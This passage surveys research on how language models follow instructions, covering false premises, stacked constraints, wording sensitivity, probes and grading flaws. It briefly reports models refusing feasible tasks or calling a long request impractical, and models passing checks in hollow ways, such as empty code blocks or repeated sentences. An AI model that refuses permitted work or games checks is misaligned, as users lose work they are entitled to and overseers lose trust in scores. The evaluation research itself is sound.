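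Other recent work finds that false premises remain a problem. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that accept images as well as text still struggled to recognize false premises, although training on questions that contain them helped significantly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

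How researchers grade such answers affects what a high score means. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a judge model receives a question, its false assumption and the correct information, and gives the answer 1 if it challenges the assumption and 0 if it doesn't. If every question on a test has a false premise, a model could get full marks by challenging every question. Doing so would make it a worse assistant, and *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions badly lowers performance on general questions.

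There is less evidence about InstructGPT's other failure, hedging on clear questions. OpenAI suspected that its raters rewarded caution, while the raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* preferred assertiveness, so preference training could push a model in either direction. Neither finding shows how often current models hedge on such questions, so it is too early to say that this failure has gone away.

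### When an odd request may be a mistake

Resisting an unusual but harmless instruction isn't always wrong, because the user may have mistyped it or not realized what it implies. An assistant that carried out every such mistake literally would be tiresome to use. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are practical. They compare them to IQ test questions, which measure a general ability through problems that people rarely meet in daily life. The comparison holds only if failures on Inverse IFEval predict failures on ordinary requests, which the researchers have not shown.

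Inverse IFEval also rewards both obedience and resistance. A model does well on question correction by refusing to choose among the options it was given, and on deliberately incorrect answers by writing errors it could easily correct. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the 22 models at question correction in English but among the weaker ones at deliberately incorrect answers, while Claude 4 Opus was nearly the reverse. Their overall English scores differ by less than three points, so those scores don't show how differently the two models behave.

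Some questions in the test leave little doubt about what the user means. In one, the user provides a passage that wrongly names H.G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, asks who wrote the book "according to this passage", and tells the model not to correct anything. A model that answers "Arthur Conan Doyle" has failed to follow the instructions.

Other requests are ambiguous. One question type includes the statement "you can only get 5 of them correct", which could be a prediction about the model's performance rather than a request for wrong answers. On questions that ask for deliberately incorrect answers, Qwen3-235B with thinking scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. A habit of answering correctly shouldn't depend so much on the language. The English wording may be less clear, or the model may follow Chinese instructions better, which is how Zhang and colleagues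 explain its higher overall score in Chinese.

The grading can be debatable too. GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 23 high-protein foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It wrote a numbered list, which the researchers count as a failure. A user who gives that instruction probably doesn't want a numbered list either, but the model did avoid bullet points.

A model with reasonable doubts about an instruction could ask what the user meant, or comply and point out the oddity. Doubao-Seed-1.6 did neither when it gave five correct answers without comment, which looks more like habit, although it may have misread the request. Researchers could better separate doubt from habit by asking each question again with an added sentence confirming that the request is intentional. If the model then complied, its first answer probably came from doubt about the user's meaning, but doubt would be a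 poor explanation if it still failed.

Doubt about whether the user meant the instruction is also a weaker justification for the failures in ReFormBench and Harness-IF. People have ordinary reasons to want an answer without bullet points, and a software project's written rules are unlikely to be accidental.

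## How many instructions a model can follow at once

A model may follow each of several instructions separately and still fail when one request contains them all. InstructGPT's developers noticed this in 2022, and researchers have since tried to measure how many instructions a model can handle. Their estimates range from one or two to about 5,000, and some of the estimates that differ most are for the same model. The tests differ in how hard each instruction is and in whether a model must follow every instruction or is scored on the share it follows.

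### Adding one constraint at a time

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints. The test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 types of constraint, each with its own checker. A task with four constraints might require an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

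Vasileva used the same difficulty settings for every number of constraints, shuffled the order of the constraints, and discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy. Averaged over the models, the instruction-level rate for *k* constraints closely follows a simple formula:

instruction-level rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

In the formula Vasileva fitted to tasks with one to eight constraints, each added constraint reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. For eight constraints, the formula gives 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. It also predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

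The task-level rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model completed fewer than half of its tasks.

| Model | Constraints met, 1 per task | 4 per task | 8 per task | 12 per task | Task-level rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
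| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models Vasileva tested fell below a 50% success rate at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that describes only the two best models, and "reliable" overstates the performance of a model that fails almost half its tasks.

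These numbers also depend on how hard the constraints were. Vasileva wanted models in a pilot to meet each one 20% to 80% of the time when it was given alone, although several turned out easier. Models rarely met the hardest ones, such as writing an exact number of characters, which few users would ask for.

### How failures multiply

If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time, as calculated earlier. The number of constraints a model can manage depends strongly on its reliability. At 90% per constraint, it has a better-than-even chance of meeting up to 6 constraints at once. At 95% the limit is 13, and at 99% it is 68.

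Vasileva attributes the collapse in task-level rates to this multiplication and describes the failures as nearly independent. But the pooled instruction-level rate for eight constraints, 40.7%, raised to the eighth power is only 0.08%. The measured task-level rate, 5.7%, is about 75 times higher.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would satisfy all eight constraints on 17% of tasks, and Llama 3.1 405B on 0.1%. Averaging these predictions across all 15 models gives 1.5%, because a few strong models account for nearly all the successes. Pooling the models' rates before the calculation gives only 0.08%.

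Differences in difficulty between constraints are a weaker explanation. If a model independently meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, it meets both 45% of the time, less than the 49% for two constraints that it meets 70% of the time each. Uneven difficulty can raise the overall rate only if easy constraints tend to appear together in some tasks and hard ones in others. Discarding impossible combinations could have produced some of this grouping. However, Vasileva found that the success rate on tasks made of easy constraints fell to about the same low level as on other tasks once they had five or six constraints, so the grouping probably explains little.

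The rest of the gap implies that failures cluster in the same answers. Among the best models, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in tasks with six. If its failures were independent, it would have completed about 40% of those tasks, but it completed at least half. Claude 4.7 Opus also completed at least half of its tasks with five constraints, compared with the 33% expected if failures were independent.

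Failures cluster for several reasons. If a task limits the number of sentences and requires their first letters to spell a five-letter word, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both constraints. A model that declines a task also fails most of its constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible tasks that they failed.

Vasileva bases the claim of near-independence on correlations between pairs of constraints, which averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both constraints always pass or fail together. Each pair's figure is the median across models, so it can miss strong clustering in a minority of them. Near-independence fairly describes a typical pair, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often a model will meet eight constraints at once, because eight constraints form 28 pairs and even weak correlations matter across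 that many.

The assumption that a model follows each instruction independently is more accurate for ManyIFEval. Harada and colleagues attached 1 to 10 compatible IFEval constraints to each of 216 writing tasks, so the task itself stayed the same as the number of constraints grew. According to Kutomanov, the share of individual constraints that GPT-4o followed fell from 94% with one constraint to 85% with ten. If it followed each of the ten independently 85% of the time, it would follow all ten in 20% of responses, and the measured rate was 21%. Harada and colleagues could also predict the rate at ten constraints from results for one to nine, with an average error of about three percentage points.

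### Whether constraints interfere with one another

Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that constraints don't interfere with one another. The correlations can't establish the second point because they are calculated only from tasks that contain both constraints in a pair. If one constraint made the other harder to meet in every such task, the effect wouldn't appear in the correlations.

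The fall in the instruction-level rate shows that constraints become harder to meet when they are combined. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If it had met each of eight constraints at that rate, and failures were independent, its task-level rate would have been 88%. At its actual rate of 80.2% per constraint, the same calculation gives 17%. Multiplication turns a moderate loss on each constraint into a large loss on the task, but it doesn't explain why the model meets each constraint less often.

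Harada and colleagues' second test, StyleMBPP, asks models to write short programs that obey up to six style rules. Kutomanov reports that when the only rule was to keep lines to 79 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. When five other rules were added, compliance with the line limit fell to 2% and 20%. One of the added rules requires a copy of a software license, which may have given the models many more lines on which to break the limit. The programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before.

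### Scores lowered by missing tags and short limits

Some models in Vasileva's test scored lower than their answers deserved because they left out required tags. Models were supposed to put the final answer between tags, and the checkers evaluated only that part. When the tags were missing, the checkers evaluated the whole response, including any working, which could easily break a word limit or a ban on a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. The other twelve models used them in at least 90%.

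Missing tags also help explain Gemini's unusual results. Across all tasks, it met 42.1% of constraints and completed 39.4% of tasks, so it usually met either all of a task's constraints or almost none. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more constraints (46.4%) but completed only 12.4% of tasks, because its failures were spread across more tasks.

Limits on response length also affected the results. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, but Vasileva allowed Claude 4.7 Opus 16,384, which raised it from tenth place to second. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro began failing more than half its tasks at five constraints instead of three.

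The ranking is therefore unreliable for models that reason at length. But missing tags can't explain the general decline, since the Llama models always used the tags and still fell below half at two constraints.

### From a dozen constraints to thousands of keywords

Other tests use instructions that are each much easier to follow on their own. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. At 500 keywords, the best model included 68%. This test, IFScale, reports the share of instructions followed, so a model can miss many keywords and still score well. If misses were independent, a model that included each keyword 99% of the time would include all 500 in fewer than 1% of reports.

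IFScale is no longer hard for leading models. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, reran it in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Several models included all 500 words, so Arize drew longer lists from a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half on a list of 2,000.

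At these lengths, models also failed in ways besides forgetting words. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. The results come from a small number of runs, and Arize acknowledges that they cover only whether the models included named items. GPT-5.5 failed more than half its tasks when given seven of Vasileva's constraints.

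In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules covered length, paragraphs, punctuation, the first word and the closing sentence, and the rest each required or banned a word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, no model followed all of them in more than 1.9% of essays.

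If failures were independent, Sonnet's results imply that it followed about 99.4% of rules when given 10 and 96.5% when given 40. If that second rate had held with 80 rules, about 9 of its 160 essays would have followed every rule. None did, so the rate probably fell further, even though a larger share of the 80 rules concerned single words.

Kutomanov tried to make every instruction equally hard and to stop instructions from affecting one another by having the model copy a text of random, unrelated words while following rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 to 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. A model with a 95% chance of making each replacement correctly would follow all 37 rules about 15% of the time, if each rule required one replacement and errors were independent.

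The first analysis also overlooked changes to words that no rule covered. A reanalysis in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) found that the model often made such changes. In 66% of the answers containing them, every required replacement was correct, so the original measure counted no errors. The new study separately counts these changes, wrong replacements, and cases where the model lost its place in the text. It defines capacity as the number of rules at which half the replacements are correct, and finds capacities of 10 to 36 rules across seven models. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 37 to 38, because both the threshold and the way of counting errors changed.

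| Test | One instruction | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | A varied and often difficult constraint | All followed | GPT-5.5 falls below half at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | A constraint from IFEval | All followed | GPT-4o reaches 21% at 10 |
| Eliav | Mostly including or avoiding a word | All followed | Best of five models reaches 1.9% at 80 |
| Kutomanov | Replacing one word with another | Share of replacements | GPT-4o mini reaches 95% at 37–38 |
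| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Including a word | Share followed | Best model of 2025 reaches 68% at 500 |
| Arize | Including a word | Share followed | GPT-5.5 reaches about 99% at 5,000 |

The first three rows are relevant to applications that need every rule to hold, but only if the rules are of similar difficulty. IFScale's results are more relevant to requests such as covering 300 topics in a long report, where a few omissions do little harm.

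### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's test, as more constraints were added, success rates fell fastest for constraints on the structure of an answer, such as an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Each added constraint lowered the success rate for these by about 7% of its original value, twice the drop for constraints on which words or letters to use. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so in 40% of cases across all tasks. They avoided a particular banned word in 98% of cases when that was the only constraint and in 90% across all tasks.

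Compliance tended to fall fastest on constraints that models narrowly missed. Vasileva gave partial scores as well as passes, so an answer of 48 words scored 0.96 when the instruction asked for 50. When told never to repeat a word, models got an average partial score of 79% but passed only 28% of the time. They apparently understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it throughout the answer.

One task was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and revised, but in two of the three pairs that had to match, the counts differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

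Some constraints look robust because models can satisfy them in an easy way. For example, 82% of the answers that met a requirement to include a certain number of code blocks contained empty blocks.

It isn't settled which constraints fail first. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, Vasileva found that constraints on relations between items weakened fastest. But in the current version, two of the four relational constraints, which ask for structured data as output, are among the slower to weaken. Constraints on words and letters weakened more slowly in both versions.

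### Order, format and nesting

Several studies have found that a constraint's position in the list affects compliance, but they disagree about which positions are best. Jaroslawicz and colleagues report a bias towards earlier instructions. According to Kutomanov's review, this bias was strongest at 150 to 200 keywords and disappeared at the highest numbers, where models missed words throughout the list. The review also describes a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 favored early words and Llama 3 8B favored late ones. In another experiment it describes, models did better when the hardest constraints came first.

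*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* tested models on lists of up to 20 constraints of the kind a business might set for its marketing texts. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more often than later ones, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did the reverse. Some of the apparent advantage of early constraints may be an effect of list length, because later positions occur only in longer lists, and nearly all the models complied less when lists had more than 15 constraints. Vasileva compared positions only among tasks with the same number of constraints and found that position had almost no effect, though those lists had at most 12 constraints.

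Eliav also wrote the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and as a list in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points). No format was consistently best. Format made the clearest difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 11 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower in a table. Many of its failed responses contained only a fragment of what looked like its own rule checking, with no essay.

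Moving the 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini, and made no clear difference for Sonnet. A developer would have to test both placements on the model they use.

There is less evidence about nested instructions, in which one instruction applies only if a condition holds. Harada and colleagues note that models scored lower on nested and sequential instructions on the ComplexBench test, but those tasks also contained more instructions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of nesting. Later sections cover how instructions accumulate during conversations and in the long documents that developers write for agents.

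### Conflicts grow with the number of pairs

Four constraints form 6 pairs and twelve form 66, so a long list has many more chances to contain a contradiction. Vasileva had to discard about 32% of random combinations of four constraints, 82% of combinations of eight and 98% of combinations of twelve. These shares are consistent with each pair having about a 6% chance of conflicting. The 6% figure depends on this set of constraints, but the risk of contradiction grows in the same way for anyone who keeps adding rules to a prompt without checking them against one another.

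Instructions can be hard to follow together even when they don't contradict each other outright. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, scored the tension between instructions and found that it was an important reason compliance fell as the number of instructions rose to ten. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, for example, models that included the required keywords were less likely to reach a target readability score, presumably because the keywords made the text harder to read.

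Vasileva also gave models deliberately impossible tasks to see which constraint they would break. When a task banned a letter but required a word containing it, models included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. A developer who doesn't notice such a conflict won't control which rule the model follows.

### What helped

Planning did not help in Vasileva's test. Three models wrote a plan before answering, while control runs had the same token limit but no planning instruction. The instruction-level rate fell by about 5% with each added constraint, with or without a plan, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with one.

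Self-correction and retries let models handle one or two more constraints before their success fell below half. When models checked and revised their own answers, the task-level success rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Elder and colleagues found that correcting answers after the model had written them brought similarly modest gains of up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

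For the retries, three other models answered each task five times, and a task counted as solved if any answer met all the constraints. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have produced. A model's five answers to a task nearly always differed, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too. Retrying also requires a way to identify a compliant answer, which is easy with checkers but much less certain with a judge model.

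A simpler remedy is to repeat the instructions at the end of the prompt. Kutomanov cites an experiment with up to five formatting constraints in which this often restored the task-level rate to between 90% and 100%. For prompts with more than about 40 rules, Eliav recommends dividing the rules among several steps or adding a separate check, but did not test either approach.

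## Whether rewording an instruction changes compliance

A reliable model should meet a requirement however the user words it. Most tests of instruction following state each task only once, so their scores can't show whether the model would have complied with a different wording. To test this, researchers have built WISE, which changes only the sentence that states a requirement, and IFEval++, which makes small changes to whole prompts.

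### One word count in twelve wordings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave 13 models 100 short questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. Each answer had to be exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words long. For WISE, they worded this requirement in different ways, collected three answers per model for each question and wording, and counted the words with a program.

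| Wording | First comparison (11 models) | Avoidance wordings (11 models) | Controls (9 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 49.2% | 54.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | | |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | | |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | | |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | | |
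| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 27.9% | 33.8% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | | 36.9% | |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | | 34.0% | |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | | 25.2% | |
| Use no word count except N | | 18.7% | |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | | | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | | | 36.7% |

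These figures leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers averaged about three words whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in collecting them. The controls also leave out two models whose settings the researchers couldn't match to those in the first comparison.

Compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9% when "Answer using exactly N words" became "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negation can't be the only reason, because compliance with "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" was as high as with the plain instruction. Control wordings without negation also lowered compliance, by 6.7 points for the longer one and by 18.2 points for the one that puts the number last.

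Of the twelve wordings, those that contain the phrase "exactly N words" stayed within 7 points of the plain instruction. Those that end in "N words" without "exactly" lost 9 to 15 points, and those that end in the number alone lost 18 to 31. Zhan and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so this is only a hypothesis, but it fits the averages better than negation does.

The effect of rewording an instruction varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with the plain word-count instruction and 83.0% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", but only 35.7% with the positive wording that puts the number last. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 54.7% to 4.7% with the "avoid" wording. A wording that lowers compliance in one model may therefore not do so in another.

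Many of the failures were near misses. Asked for five words on the largest planet, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain instruction but added a sixth word, "here", under the "avoid" wording. Other answers were much too short. DeepSeek Chat answered the same question with only "Jupiter" when told to use no word count except 5. Of all answers to that wording, 9.3% had at most two words, compared with 0.5% for the plain instruction.

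### Other requirements

Wording also mattered when six of the models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording, mostly because models left the keyword out. The differences were smaller with a looser requirement of 8 to 12 words, where the rates were 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6%, in the same order.

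When the answer had to be only valid JSON (a text format for structured data), the order reversed. The positive wording did worst at 13.1%, and the "avoid" wording did best at 20.6%. But this gain came entirely from GPT-4o mini, whose pass rate rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The other five models together did slightly worse with the "avoid" wording, and four of the six almost never passed with any wording.

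### Rankings and human readers

Zhan and colleagues also checked whether the wording changed how the models ranked. "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs, the most of any wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first. The other avoidance wordings reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs.

The 24.1% is 13 of 54 pairs. In eight of the 13, the two models scored within five points of each other under one of the wordings, so chance could account for some of these reversals. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.7% to 24.0%.

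Five people judged whether six of the wordings required exactly N words, at each of the four targets, to check whether the odd wordings were simply unclear. All 20 judgments were yes for the plain instruction and for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models complied with the second 12.2 points less often. For each of the three wordings that lowered compliance most, 18 of 20 judgments were yes. People therefore understood wordings that models often failed to follow, although slight ambiguity may have contributed to the largest drops in compliance. The check didn't cover the two positive controls.

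The rates come from an unusual setting. The answers were very short, the models had no system prompt, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which it might have used to count the words in a draft before answering. The 18-point fall for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" matters more in practice, because a developer might well put that sentence in a prompt, while hardly anyone would write "Use no word count except 8".

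### Telling a model what not to write

A ban on a particular word is a different case, since it has no positive equivalent. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested such bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade the expected word. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give that word without the ban. The chance of a violation then roughly followed this formula, where σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward model:

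P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The 44% figure partly reflects the task, because "Paris" has no good one-word substitute. Individual prompts also varied widely around the curve.

In most cases where the model used a forbidden word, the ban had lowered the word's probability too little or hardly at all. The ban raised the probability, as people commonly worry it will, in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Among prompts where the word's probability without the ban (P₀) was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. Part of this difference arises because Rana counted an answer as a failure if it contained the word.

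*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that models writing code follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress its usual approach. In that study, compliance was 9.3 points lower for constraints that went against models' habits, regardless of encoding, so what an instruction asks for can matter more than its wording.

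### Ten versions of every IFEval prompt

For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues used a language model to write nine variants of each IFEval prompt. One of the original prompts is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

| Kind of variant (three of each) | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A blog-style article on the same subject, still at least 400 words |
| Added constraint | The original request, with blank lines between plain-text paragraphs |
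| Changed requirement | The same blog post at around 450 words |

If a constraint had no number or other setting to change, the model changed the task instead. A program marked each answer against the original or changed constraint and ignored any added constraint. To remove faulty variants, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini each prompt and the code for marking its answer. In a trial, GPT-5-mini missed three of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

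Their measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a task only if it passes all *k* versions:

reliable@k = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

Each p is 1 if the model passes that version and 0 if it fails, and the final score is the average over all tasks. Here is a small example with four tasks and four versions of each:

| Task | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
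| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model passes every original prompt, so it would score 100% on an ordinary test. It passes 14 of the 16 versions, or 87.5%, but passes all four versions of half the prompts, so its reliable@4 is 50%.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, usually having them choose the most likely token at each step. Each of the three middle columns below covers four prompts: the original and three variants of one kind.

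| Model | Original | Rephrasing | Added constraint | Changed requirement | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Going from the original prompts to all ten versions lowered GPT-5's score by 18.3% of its starting value, the smallest drop of any model, and Qwen3-0.6B's by 61.8%, the largest. These drops combine the effects of rewording and of changing the request, since only the rephrased prompts keep the request the same. For most models, rephrasing lowered scores less than the other changes did.

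The score would fall even if the variants were no harder than the originals, because a model has to pass every version of a task. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independent of the others, it would pass all four rephrasing prompts on 85% of tasks and all ten versions on 66%. Its actual scores were higher in both cases, so its failures cluster in certain tasks.

The repeated runs described earlier showed that scores also fall when the prompt stays the same. Repetition alone accounts for more than half of the fall from the original prompts to all ten versions for Qwen3-8B, and less than a third for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This comparison is rough, because the repeated runs sampled tokens at random and the IFEval++ runs didn't, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency has little to do with wording.

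The drop in compliance depended heavily on the type of constraint. Across six leading models, average compliance with an instruction to write the entire answer in capital letters fell from 79.7% to 38.7% when all ten versions had to pass, while compliance with an instruction to include a title fell only from 99.1% to 96.0%. Model rankings also changed. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

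### Three remedies for inconsistency

Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that a user could pick a better version. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a prompt the model follows gets a higher score than one it fails, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52 to 0.55, and measuring how familiar the prompt's text was to the model gave 0.50 to 0.53. A classifier that read the model's internal state reached 0.76, which they say is still far from reliable.

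They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had passed all ten versions on 34.8% of tasks. Training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered that score, while training on other variants of IFEval's prompts raised it above 45%. They had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

The most effective remedy was using a program to pick a passing answer from several attempts, though gains leveled off at around 12 answers per prompt. More reasoning usually helped, but it hurt Qwen3-32B. A system prompt telling models to follow instructions more carefully didn't help, and giving a model a persona sometimes made it follow them less well.

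### Signals inside the model

The classifier that predicted failures builds on *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024), which used linear probes. These are simple classifiers that estimate whether the model will comply from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. The probes worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction. For example, a probe trained on keyword constraints might be useless for length limits. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction the probe associated with success raised compliance only slightly.

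Heo and colleagues concluded that this direction was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. If so, a request's wording can make a model fail at something it could otherwise do, which would fit WISE's results. But the evidence for the link to phrasing comes from only 20 prompts and two Llama 2 models.

Later work supports the claim that internal states carry some information about compliance. Dong and colleagues trained probes on 400 prompts, and the probes also worked on prompts not used in training, though all the prompts used IFEval's types of constraint. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states improved estimates of compliance somewhat but remained inadequate in more complex cases. *SAIF* (2025) found that steering a model towards an instruction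 required carefully combining several internal features, which is a reason to doubt that one direction governs compliance in general.

None of these results tests the link to phrasing. A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, argues that a model whose outcomes vary must represent the difference internally, so finding it is unsurprising. The study's best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone came within 17 points of that. A probe for compliance might likewise partly detect something as simple as prompt length.

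### When the grading is at fault

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from graders that reject correct answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on a multiple-choice science test by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. When a judge model graded its written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

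Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When people graded a sample of the answers, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others.

The objection is partly valid for instruction-following tests. Dong and colleagues had to correct dozens of IFEval's prompts, including one that asked for the letter "o" at least six times while the checker required fewer than six. In WISE's JSON test, most failures were answers that a program couldn't parse, but some of these contained valid JSON inside the markers that chat applications use to display code, and a more tolerant grader would have passed them.

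This argument applies much less to WISE's word counts. Hua and colleagues studied questions whose correct answers can take many forms, but a six-word answer to a request for five words is wrong however the user words the request. The checker also counted words the same way for every wording. Replacing it with a judge model might make the scores look steadier even if compliance were not, because judges often pass answers that break a limit.

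A score from a single wording therefore measures how well a model handles that wording as well as the requirement itself. IFEval reduces the problem by varying how it phrases its constraints, but it gives each task only once, so it can't separate the two. Zhan and colleagues recommend also reporting the average over several wordings (42.5% in their first comparison), the worst result (28.9%) and the gap between the best and worst (21.2 points). They warn that the worst result depends on which wordings the testers choose, and anyone can lower it by adding a stranger one. If an application always sends the same instruction, the most useful score for its developer is the one for that exact wording on the model that will receive it.

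## Whether instructions hold through a conversation

A user who doesn't want bullet points usually says so once and expects every later reply to comply. But most of the tests described so far grade the reply to a single message. In a conversation, the instruction may be many turns back (a turn is one user message and its reply), with unrelated questions in between.

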